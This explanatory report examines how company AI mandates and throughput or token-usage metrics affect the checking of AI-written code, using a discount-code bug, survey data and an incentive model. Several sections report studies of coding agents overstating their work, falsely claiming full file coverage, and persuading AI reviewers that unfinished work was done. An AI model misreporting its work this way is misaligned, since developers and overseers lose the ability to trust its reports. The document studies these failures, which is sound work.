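# Management mandates, throughput metrics and the review of AI-generated code

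## What does it take to check code that an AI agent wrote?

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change to shared code before the change takes effect. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces the practice to a 1976 paper on inspections at IBM, where a review meant planning, preparation, rework and follow-up. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the lighter version that now dominates in both companies and open-source projects, in which the reviewer reads the change in an online tool and comments on it there.

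Many code changes now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and report what they did. Since 2025, many companies have told their developers to use such tools, and some have set targets for the output they expect. To find out whether these demands change how much checking people do, we need to know what the checking consists of and who does it.

### One change, from request to merge

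Suppose an online shop accepts discount codes, and customers who paste in a code with a stray space at the end get an error message. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent finds the line in the shop's code that looks up what the customer typed, and inserts a step before it that removes spaces. It also writes a new test, which is a small program that runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. The new test enters "SPRING10" followed by a space and checks that the discount is applied. The agent runs all 212 of the shop's tests, every one passes, and it reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. An agent claim is a statement like this one that an agent makes about its own work.

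The change now becomes a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code that others can comment on and approve before anyone accepts it. Either the developer or the agent can open it. *Copilot coding agent* (2025), from GitHub, a widely used platform for shared code, describes an agent that opens a pull request, pushes its changes and then requests a review. The reviewer sees the changed lines, a description, and the results of automated tests in a tab that GitHub's *Pull requests* calls "Checks".

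The author or an automated tool picks a reviewer, who comments on particular lines, waits for revisions, and then approves or rejects the pull request. Merging it adds the changes to the shared code, and customers get them in the next release. If the changes cause trouble, a developer can merge a revert, which undoes them. Researchers often count reverts as a sign of defects, but this is a rough measure because a team may fix a defect with a new change instead, or never notice it.

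The discount-code change is wrong. It fixes the stray-space bug, but the agent's new step removes every space, including those in the middle of a code, and the shop has an older code, "BLACK FRIDAY", that contains one. After the change, the shop looks for "BLACKFRIDAY", finds nothing and rejects the customer's code. None of the 212 tests uses a code with a space inside it, so "all tests pass" is true. The agent's new test doesn't catch the error because it covers only the case described in the request.

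AI-written changes to real products can also fix one problem and cause another. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team realised only after the change had gone in. Other interviewees described changes that pass their tests but do harm elsewhere in the product, where only someone who knows that area would think to look.

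### The author's check and the colleague's review

Two people could have kept the Black Friday code from failing. The developer who made the request could have read the changed line or tried a few real codes. This is the author's check, and the developer is usually called the author even when they wrote none of the lines. The programmer Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, sets a high standard for this check: "if you haven't seen the code do the right thing yourself, it doesn't work."

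*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent made a real edit but a false claim about its effect, and only the user's restart of the server revealed the problem. The user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and asserted that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only when the user objected. Its routine was throwing away every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment.

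The colleague's review comes later and from someone else. Some platforms enforce this separation. If a GitHub project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, and another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Many changes get no such second review. In public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests; the corresponding share for human-written ones was 21.5%. They also found that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

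The author or the reviewer may fail to check the code, and each may be relying on the other to do it. One reviewer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed complained of authors who push out whatever the agent produced and expect "other people to be the checks and balances". Another said that he used to read a change less rigorously when he knew its author wrote code that works, but that he no longer can because he cannot tell how closely the author looked at it.

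In automated review, an AI system reads the pull request and can either only comment or also approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the required number, but only where someone has enabled this. An AI reviewer may catch the Black Friday bug, and faster than a person would, but a persuasive write-up can also mislead it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one researcher's account of heavy use on hard tasks, reports that agents' descriptions sometimes persuaded AI reviewers that unfinished work was finished, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. His tasks were far from routine programming, where he expects these problems to be rarer.

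### Why an agent's report can look better than its work

Misleading reports are common enough to matter in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues took 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. A report can contain such a claim even when the code is fine, so this figure doesn't measure how much agent-written code is broken. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, overstated success was the most common fault, at 69.3%.

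Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or did not mention the gap. Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they covered every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general.

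The most likely cause is training, though nobody has confirmed it. Developers of AI models have people, programs or other models grade a model's answers, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent. A grader who sees a convincing summary but not all the work behind it may end up grading the summary. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and in which training on human approval made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. An honest "I read 60 of the 100 files" may then score below a false "I read them all", so training would discourage the admission. This hardly matters on an easy task, where doing the work takes little more effort than claiming to have done it, but the difference grows when the task is long or tedious. Smyth and colleagues did not test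 this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) adds a reason specific to programming. A crash or a failed test gives the agent a clear signal at once, while a violated business rule, as with the Black Friday code, often gives none. Training on such signals may in effect teach agents that a task is finished once the code runs.

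### What review is for, and why it is slow

Reviewers look for defects, but evidence from before coding agents suggests that review also served other purposes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding from Microsoft that only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) discusses two surveys in which removing functional defects ranked third among people's reasons for reviewing. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, so that more than one person can repair it. It gives senior developers a chance to teach, and it makes a second person share responsibility for the decision to ship. Osmani gives the example of an engineer on call at two in the morning, who has nobody to ask if the code's author cannot explain why it works.

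*The End of Code Review* uses evidence of this kind to argue that agents can supersede human inspection, since human reviewers seldom catch deep errors. The same evidence also suggests that if the main benefit of review is that people come to understand the code, an AI reviewer that finds more bugs does not replace it, and a company could lose much of that understanding without any early rise in defects. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Mentoring already seems to be suffering. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 62% agreed that their review exchanges now feel less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed.

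The slow part of review is working out what the change is meant to do. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) names understanding the change, including its motivation and purpose, as the main challenge for reviewers. The discount-code fix, for example, is a single line that removes all spaces. The reviewer can't tell from that line whether this is a mistake or the shop wants "SPRING 10" to work too. To find out, the reviewer has to find the original request, learn what codes exist, and ask the author.

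Reviewers used to save time by asking the author about a change, but a developer who submits agent-written code may not know the answer. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said they now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often, and 56% reported spending more effort on verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem. One reviewer, who often stops at code that nobody seems to need, asks the author "do we mean to do that?" and says the answer is often no. Asked about written descriptions, 47% said they now lack needed context less often, and 20% said more often. Yet more respondents reported spending extra time on poorly explained changes than reported spending less. These are developers' impressions at a single company. An agent can write a full description of what it changed, but the reviewer may still not know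 whether anyone wanted the change. Some practitioners now call review the slowest step in delivering software.

### What a company can count

Researchers cannot observe reviewers' attention directly, so they count signs of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one company over 28 months, uses a few such measures. Review coverage is the share of pull requests that receive at least one review, with human and automated coverage counted separately. A substantive review is a human review with at least one written comment, and a silent approval is a human approval with none. For example, suppose an AI system reviews six of ten pull requests, and people review eight of the ten, commenting on three and approving five without comment. Automated coverage is then 60% and human coverage 80%, but only 30% of the pull requests had a substantive review.

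These counts are poor evidence of how carefully anyone checked the code. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully for half an hour or only glanced at whether the tests passed, and a comment may be about spelling. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial-technology startup, describes an engineer who approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A fall in substantive review is therefore a warning that people may be checking less, but it is a weak measure of how much checking is done. The author's own check is even harder to study, because a developer who tries out a change before passing it on usually leaves no record of it.

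Managers tend to measure output and AI use rather than checking. A throughput metric counts the units of work each person finishes in a given period, most often merged pull requests per engineer per month. The discount-code change adds one to that count whether or not anybody tested it with "BLACK FRIDAY". A usage metric measures how much a person uses AI tools, for example in active days or in tokens, the units of text in which suppliers measure and bill AI use. These metrics often accompany an AI mandate, a top-down commitment to AI use or AI-driven output, ranging from a stated expectation to enforced adoption.

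Reviewers may read code less closely because managers press them for speed, or simply because agents produce more code than reviewers have time to read, which could happen in a company with no targets. A drop in checking therefore doesn't show that mandates or metrics caused it. The quality of the code that ships is a separate question from how closely people check it or why, since tests and automated review may catch some of what people no longer look for.

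## What have companies required of developers since 2025?

Pressure on developers to use AI has ranged from a chief executive's statement that everyone should use it to the dismissal of engineers who had not set it up. Companies have also graded staff on their use of AI, let them compete over how many tokens they consume, and set targets for merged changes. The measures and the penalties for falling short vary from case to case. Some of the evidence comes from executives who published their memos or spoke under their own names, but much of the rest comes from leaked documents or from developers who asked reporters not to name them.

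### A stated expectation at Shopify

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, told staff in a memo that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". He posted the memo publicly in April because, he claimed, someone was already leaking it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*. Outsiders can rarely read such a policy in its author's own words.

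Lütke set no minimum number of prompts, tokens or merged changes, but extracts reproduced by Willison (2025) show that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. Fortune (2025) also quotes his rule that before asking for more people or resources, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". A team that fails to make the case gets no new hire, so this penalty falls on the whole team.

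The research firm Forrester objected, in *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI*, that nobody can prove a negative. A team can show that an AI tool failed at a job last week, but not that a better prompt or a newer model would fail too. Shopify's hiring rule could affect code review directly, because a team may want to hire engineers to review code. If pull requests wait for days, the team has to explain why an AI reviewer couldn't clear them before it can ask for another experienced engineer.

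Some expectations leave developers more freedom. LeadDev's *AI coding mandates are driving developers to the brink* (2025) describes ChargeLab, an electric-vehicle charging software company, where management set a goal of saving $1 million in a year with AI but let engineers choose their own tools. After some initial resistance, all 40 engineers were using AI coding tools daily by April 2025. The chief technology officer reported a productivity gain of roughly 40%, but this figure came from an internal survey, so it is weak evidence of what the team produced.

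### Dismissal at Coinbase

Coinbase, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange based in the United States, fired engineers for not adopting AI tools, according to its chief executive, Brian Armstrong. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in August 2025 on the account he gave on a podcast. The company had bought licences for two AI coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and Armstrong heard that getting engineers to use them might take quarters. He posted a message telling every engineer to start by the end of the week. Those who missed the deadline had to explain why at a Saturday meeting with him. Some had just come back from a trip, which he accepted as a good reason. He said that others had no good reason and "got fired".

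Armstrong didn't say how many people he dismissed, and Coinbase did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Engineers only had to set up the tools. Armstrong told them they didn't have to use them every day until the company had done some training, so an engineer could meet the deadline and go on writing and reviewing code as before. The dismissals are therefore good evidence of pressure to adopt AI, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone at Coinbase checked code less carefully. Their main effect may have been on the people who stayed. Armstrong said the episode made clear how important AI was at the company.

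### Performance reviews at Meta and JPMorgan

In November 2025, Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a "core expectation" in 2026. The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025), relying on a memo seen by Business Insider, reports that Meta wanted to reward people who used AI to get exceptional results, either in their own work or by improving their team's. AI would not count in 2025 reviews, but the company encouraged employees to record their AI achievements in their self-assessments. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the policy was fully in force by February 2026.

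Fortune (2026) reported in January that Meta's new review system, Checkpoint, would sort employees into four categories, and that an internal memo set out their bonus multipliers. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) puts the bonus for the highest performers at more than 200%. AI-driven impact is only part of what Meta assesses, so these figures don't show how much a developer would lose by avoiding AI. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the greater emphasis on outstanding performance, but the details come from internal documents.

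News reports differ on what Meta grades. HR Grapevine's *'Core priority'* (2025) describes rewards for employees who score highly on AI usage, but Gale's own word was "impact", which suggests that Meta grades results. A developer can raise their usage by leaving an agent running overnight, but that alone achieves nothing for the company. Impact is harder to measure, so a manager may judge it by a number that is easy to get, such as tokens or merged pull requests.

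Managers at the bank JPMorgan Chase track a simpler metric, how often their staff use AI tools. The bank has asked its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists to make these tools part of their regular work, according to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. Internal systems label some of them "light users" and others "heavy users". The article reports only that AI use may influence performance reviews, so the penalty for being a light user is uncertain. By this measure, a developer who consults an agent twenty times a day and reads none of its code would look better than a colleague who consults it twice and tests everything.

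### Rankings by token use

A ranking can put pressure on people even if no manager set it up. One Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use across the company's more than 85,000 staff and called it "Claudeonomics", after Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It displayed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis, who draws on reporting by The Information. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average per employee. Munis estimates that these cost more than $1.4 million, even at the lowest price for the Claude model used in the estimate.

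A low rank carried no formal penalty, and people competed for status. Some ran agents for hours just to raise their totals. This wasted money, but it didn't necessarily make the code in Meta's products worse, since an agent that researches something nobody asked for may never open a pull request.

The leaderboard went offline in April 2026, two days after The Information reported on it. A notice in its place gave the reason as the sharing of its data outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that management had not asked the employee to take it down. Meta also had a separate official dashboard of token counts for software engineers, The Information reported. OpenAI had an employee leaderboard at the time too, and its top user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week in March.

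Amazon closed its own unofficial ranking in May. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had told staff token use would not affect their performance reviews, but that several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers watched it anyway. Even if they were wrong, employees who believe this have the same reason to raise their token use as employees under a formal rule.

Some executives openly encouraged heavy spending on AI tokens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He did not explain why half of salary was the right amount, and Nvidia makes the chips that run much of this AI. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Neither remark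 is evidence that an average engineer who spends more will produce more.

### Targets counted in code

Few companies have said publicly that they set targets in merged pull requests. The clearest case is the company that He and colleagues studied, which set out to double its merged changes. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo that Amazon published in October, vice president Terkowitz (2026) acknowledges that the company has in some cases measured "throughput metrics like code changes and reviews" because long-term results are slow to appear and hard to isolate. The memo includes no numerical target or penalty for missing one.

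Other companies have counted code but not merges. Shibu (2025) reported in *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* that AI wrote 33% of new code at Coinbase in August 2025, and that the goal was 50% by the end of September. A company can reach such a share without producing more code, either by having AI write what people used to write or simply by having people write less.

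In the LeadDev article from April 2025, some unnamed developers said their companies published how much code each developer had generated with AI, in weekly reports or on public leaderboards. LeadDev also describes a popular usage metric, the acceptance rate, which is the share of an AI tool's suggestions that a developer accepts. Critics object that it counts bad suggestions along with good ones. It can also penalise developers for checking suggestions. For example, if a tool suggests a line that strips every space from a customer's discount code, a developer who rejects it because a code like "BLACK FRIDAY" contains a space lowers their acceptance rate. Accepting every suggestion would give them a score of 100%.

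### The reasons companies give

Armstrong's stated reason was slow uptake. Lütke had a similar worry and wrote that many people give up on AI after one prompt fails to produce the ideal result. Yet by August 2025 most programmers at large companies had at least tried the tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey of 500 such programmers in the United States in which 92% were already using them, though GitHub, which sells one of the tools, ran the survey. Since then, the gap seems to be between having a tool and relying on it. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, puts adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 78% but daily use at only 50%. One engineering leader she quotes blames procurement for the difference, in which case ordering engineers to use the tool more would not address the cause.

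Fear of competitors is another motive. An engineering manager at ChargeLab told LeadDev that AI "is also helping our competitor", so a company that goes without it starts at a disadvantage. Lütke put it more strongly, calling stagnation "almost certain" for people who opt out and describing it as "slow-motion failure". Such arguments support learning to use AI, but a company can't use them to decide how much use is enough or which number to track.

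Companies also want a return on what they spend. Coinbase had already paid for its licences when Armstrong set his deadline, and ChargeLab stated its goal in dollars saved. According to LeadDev, companies also hope, less openly, that AI will let them employ fewer expensive developers. When Coinbase cut 14% of its staff in May 2026, Armstrong said that changes caused by AI had influenced the decision (Fortune, 2026).

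Amazon offers the most direct defence of usage metrics. Terkowitz calls them "deeply flawed" but writes that they correlate well with the results Amazon cares about, partly because the teams that have most embraced AI deliver more. That may be true, though he gives no figures. The correlation would also appear if Amazon's strongest teams had been the quickest to take up AI, and pushing other teams to use it more would then help less than the correlation suggests.

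### How many developers feel the pressure

A survey from October 2026 suggests that this pressure reaches well beyond a few famous companies. Adaptavist, a firm that sells software and services to development teams, surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports these results among others:

| Developers' answer | Share |
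|---|---|
| They are asked to do more with fewer resources because of AI expectations | 60% |
| AI use is becoming a formal performance metric | 58% |
| They use AI more often than necessary to meet expectations | 52% |
| Their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work | 47% |
| They worry about losing their job if they do not use AI | 37% |

Sugue's article may overstate the 52% figure when it opens with the claim that half of developers use AI "mainly" to show management that they are adopting it. A developer who uses AI a little more than necessary may still use it mostly because it helps. The 58% figure is a share of developers, several of whom could work for the same employer, so it isn't the share of companies that have such a metric. It is also based on what developers believe about their employers' policies, and those beliefs may be wrong.

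Matt Saunders, who leads Adaptavist's work on software delivery, used the survey to argue that companies should measure outcomes instead of AI adoption and give developers more time and support. He may be right, but Adaptavist sells help to software teams and benefits when managers believe those teams are struggling. An independent survey would be much better evidence of how common mandates are.

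Independent journalism supports the claim that such pressure exists, although interviews can't show how widespread it is. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, a designer at a midsized technology company reports being told to use agents to make broad changes across the company's code, and sees "no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure". The article also quotes a complaint that output quality matters less than "our willingness to participate". 404 Media withheld its interviewees' names because they feared retaliation or had signed confidentiality agreements.

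Most of Adaptavist's questions relevant to mandates concern AI use, and none of the reported figures covers targets for merged changes or time spent on review. The closest figure is the 60% who have to do more with fewer resources. A developer in that position may well read code less carefully, but the survey doesn't show that anyone did.

### Changes since the middle of 2026

Several companies have since turned against token use as a goal, mostly because of the cost. Uber had used up its annual AI coding budget by April. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May he found it hard to draw a direct link between higher AI consumption and more useful features, according to Business Standard's *Beyond tokenmaxxing*. ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Uber had introduced a cap of $1,500 per employee per month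 by June. In July, three months after the Claudeonomics leaderboard went offline, Meta said it was considering token budgets for its engineers.

Microsoft followed in August, when executive vice president Jay Parikh told staff in an internal memo that "tokenmaxxing", the pursuit of high token use for its own sake, "is not what we are optimizing for". Parikh wrote that the company wanted "more impact per token" rather than lower token use, so Microsoft still expects its engineers to use AI. The Indian Express' *Why Microsoft is cracking down on 'tokenmaxxing' despite strong earnings*, which relies on 404 Media's report of the memo, adds that every division would get a target for its token budget. Microsoft declined to comment when ITPro asked whether the report was true.

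Budgets remove the reason to run agents on pointless work. They could also discourage some checking, because having an agent retest a change or an AI system review it also uses tokens. A developer close to the monthly limit might skip those checks.

Amazon's October memo does more than limit spending. In it, Terkowitz tells engineers that if AI does not help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reason and take it to their manager. But Amazon still uses its usage metrics. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Terkowitz encourages managers to find out why the lightest AI users on their teams use it so little, and to check whether the heaviest users' output is rising to match their usage.

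Amazon's preferred alternative still involves counting finished work. According to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*, Marc Brooker, another senior Amazon engineer, said that the company looks at "feature velocity", including product launches and successful changes to the software that customers use. This measure gives developers some reason to check their code if Amazon leaves out changes that later cause trouble. But if a change counts as successful once it goes live without an immediate failure, the one containing the Black Friday bug would count too.

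In September 2026 Lütke, whose memo was the first of these mandates, complained that some Shopify workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

### What these metrics reward

Usage metrics reward people for using the tool, and throughput metrics reward them for merging changes. Neither measures how carefully anyone checked the code.

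In the discount-code example, the tokens that the agent uses to write the fix count toward the developer's usage whether or not the fix works. Asking the agent to try twenty more codes raises the usage figure further, so a usage metric can accidentally encourage some automated checking. The ten minutes that a person might spend reading the changed line and remembering "BLACK FRIDAY" don't add to the usage figure. They also delay the merge, and a throughput metric counts only merges.

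Amazon's throughput metrics include reviews as well as code changes, but a plain count of reviews doesn't distinguish a hasty approval without comments from a careful reading. A company that replaces its token leaderboard with a target for merged changes may waste less money on AI, but the new target still won't show whether anyone checked the code.

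## Why would a target counted in merged changes discourage checking?

A count of merged changes can be a fair guide to how much a team gets done, as long as nobody is trying to raise it. A target gives people a reason to raise it, even in ways that produce nothing useful. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, described a similar problem in monetary policy. A statistic that a central bank tries to control tends to stop behaving as it did, because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets (McIntyre, 2000). Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, extended Goodhart's law to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave the law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."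 One of her examples is the upper second-class degree, which becomes less informative about a student the more everyone expects students to get one.

A developer with a target could split the discount-code fix into three pull requests, one each for the new step, the test and a line of documentation. The count triples and customers notice no difference, but nobody has checked the code any less. Goodhart's law therefore explains why the count might stop being informative, but not why checking would decline, which depends on how developers divide their time.

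### Two tasks, one of them measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which the test leaves out.

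Suppose a developer divides time between producing changes and checking them, and the developer's effort depends only on the total hours worked. If the employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each merged change, moving an hour from checking to producing raises the bonus without adding effort, so the developer stops checking. Without a bonus, the developer gains nothing by moving the hour and is willing to divide the time as the employer prefers. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if work is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind pays only a fixed wage, even if the other task is easy to measure and the worker doesn't mind risk.

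The proof needs several assumptions:

- Tasks compete for a single pool of attention, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on another.
- Pay rises in a straight line with measured output.
- The employer has no measure at all of the second task.
- People do a certain amount of work without any incentive, and don't care how they divide it.

The first assumption is realistic for a developer whose week is already full. Pay rarely rises with every merge, although a ranking or a performance review can have a similar effect. Companies can partly measure checking, for example by counting review comments. The last assumption is the least realistic, since many developers would hate to ship broken code.

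Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases where the tasks are not perfect substitutes. The best bonus per unit of the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more production, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more checking. $C_{12}$ describes how much harder or easier extra work on one task makes extra work on the other, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. The term $r\sigma_1^2$ lowers the bonus when workers dislike risk and the measure is noisy.

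If the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the best bonus for merging shrinks as checking becomes more valuable and can reach zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is larger. For instance, a developer who tries out each change may learn the code well enough to write the next one faster. A reward for merging would then encourage checking too.

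### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a developer takes one hour to produce a change with an agent, then spends either an hour checking it thoroughly or 15 minutes checking it quickly. A defect escapes 20% of quick checks and 8% of thorough ones. Assume for now that the reviewer approves every change. Each escaped defect takes up 20 hours of staff time, as support staff answer complaints and developers find and fix the fault. The author of the change spends 5 of those hours.

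| | Thorough check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per change | 2 | 1.25 |
| Merged changes in a 40-hour week | 20 | 32 |
| Chance of an escaped defect | 8% | 20% |
| Expected defects from the week's work | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Cost of those defects to the company | 32 hours | 128 hours |

The extra 45 minutes of checking lowers the chance of a defect by 12 percentage points. This saves the company an expected 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 hours, well over the 0.75 hours the check takes. The author saves only 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 hours, which is less than the check takes, so an author who thinks only about their own hours will skip it.

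Even without a target, the author bears too little of the harm from a defect to justify the check. But an author on a fixed salary loses little by spending 45 minutes checking as the company would like, because the company has already paid for that time. With a target, the author could spend those 45 minutes on work that counts towards it, completing 0.6 of a merged change at the faster pace.

The level of the target matters too. An author who needs 20 merges a week can check every change thoroughly. One who needs 25 has time to check 11 changes thoroughly and 14 quickly, and one who needs 32 can't check any thoroughly. If authors are ranked by merges instead, no number of merges removes the pressure to check quickly, because one more can always improve an author's position.

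Thorough checking is not always best for the company. With these numbers, it saves time overall only if a defect would take up more than 6.25 hours, and a defect in a prototype that nobody relies on may take up far less. Better agents could also make the quick check the right choice. If defects escaped only 4% of quick checks and 1% of thorough ones, the extra 45 minutes of checking would save the company only 36 minutes on average, even at 20 hours per defect.

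### Who repairs the defect, and when it appears

The author's choice also changes when their share of the repair work passes 6.25 hours. If authors repair their own defects and bear 10 of the 20 hours, a thorough check saves them 1.2 hours and is worth their time. If a separate team handles all repairs, the check saves them no time. Authors at two companies with the same target could therefore do quite different amounts of checking.

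How much quick checking raises the count also depends on how long defects take to appear. In the first week, before any have come back, the author merges 12 more changes with quick checks than with thorough ones. If defects then come back steadily and each takes 5 hours to repair, a quickly checked change takes 2.25 hours on average, including 1 hour of repair, and a thoroughly checked one takes 2.4 hours, including 0.4. The author then merges about 17.8 new changes a week with quick checks and 16.7 with thorough ones, a gain of only about one.

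An author whose defects stay hidden keeps the larger advantage for longer. If the discount-code change goes live in June, customers may not try "BLACK FRIDAY" until November. By then the author may have had a good mid-year performance review or moved to another team. When the author repairs the fault, the fix counts as another merged change.

### The reviewer's incentive

Reviewing a colleague's change helps that colleague's count but takes time from the reviewer's own work. The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. In the invented example, a developer could use those hours to merge 3 to 5 thoroughly checked changes, or about 5 to 8 quickly checked ones.

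Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a similar case, in which people divide their time between individual projects and a team effort, and nobody can measure how much each person contributes to the team. They call it dangerous to reward the individual projects, because people may then neglect the team's work.

A reviewer with a target can ignore a colleague's pull request, but the colleague may then ignore the reviewer's. Approving without comment avoids this and takes a minute, after which the colleague's change merges and the reviewer goes back to writing code. A careful objection might take an hour and delay the colleague too. Both developers' counts are higher if they approve each other's changes quickly, but the defects they miss affect customers and whoever has to repair them.

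Setting the target for a whole team gives reviewers a reason not to leave a colleague's change waiting, since every merge helps them too, but it gives them no reason to read the change carefully. Simply counting reviews wouldn't either. If a review earned as much credit as a merge, someone could earn 60 credits in an hour of one-minute approvals, but less than one in an hour of producing and checking code.

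Coding agents add to the reviewer's burden because they reduce the work of producing changes more than the work of reviewing them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. They use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a change arrives without a clear reason, evidence that it works, or a person who will look after it. An author who saves 45 minutes by skipping the check may take more than 45 minutes of the reviewer's time, because the reviewer first has to find out what the change was for.

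Reviewers can refuse to do this work. Rahman and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to postpone, redirect or reject a pull request when such information was missing. If reviewers do this consistently, authors have a reason to check their code before submitting it, since a rejected change adds nothing to the count. But the survey relied on hypothetical scenarios and self-reported behaviour. A reviewer who is behind on their own merge target may be less strict in practice, particularly with a colleague who will soon review their code.

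### Why usage metrics work differently

Raising a token count takes little of a developer's attention, because an agent can run while the developer reads someone else's code. A usage metric is therefore less likely than a merge target to directly reduce the time developers spend checking code.

A usage metric can still create more code to check. A developer could fix the stray-space bug by hand in two minutes, with a line that removes spaces only at the end of a code, and would understand the fix completely. The metric gives the developer a reason to hand the job to an agent, and they then have to check a line they didn't write. If the agent also rewrites the rest of the checkout page, it uses more tokens, and the reviewer has to read several hundred lines instead of one.

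If a company sets targets for both token use and merged changes, a developer who generates a feature nobody needs gets credit for the tokens and can get credit again by having the feature merged.

### What could keep developers checking

Authors with a target still need any required approval, but a reviewer can satisfy that rule by approving without comment. A good reviewer will stop some defects, but may also give the author less reason to look for them. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the defects, and the author can fix each of those in 2 hours instead of 5. A defect then takes the author an average of 3.5 hours to fix, and a thorough check saves the author 0.42 hours rather than 0.6. The company is still better off with the reviewer because fewer defects reach customers.

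Factories have faced the same problem with piece rates, which pay workers for each item they make. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing and that factories that use them often monitor quality carefully.

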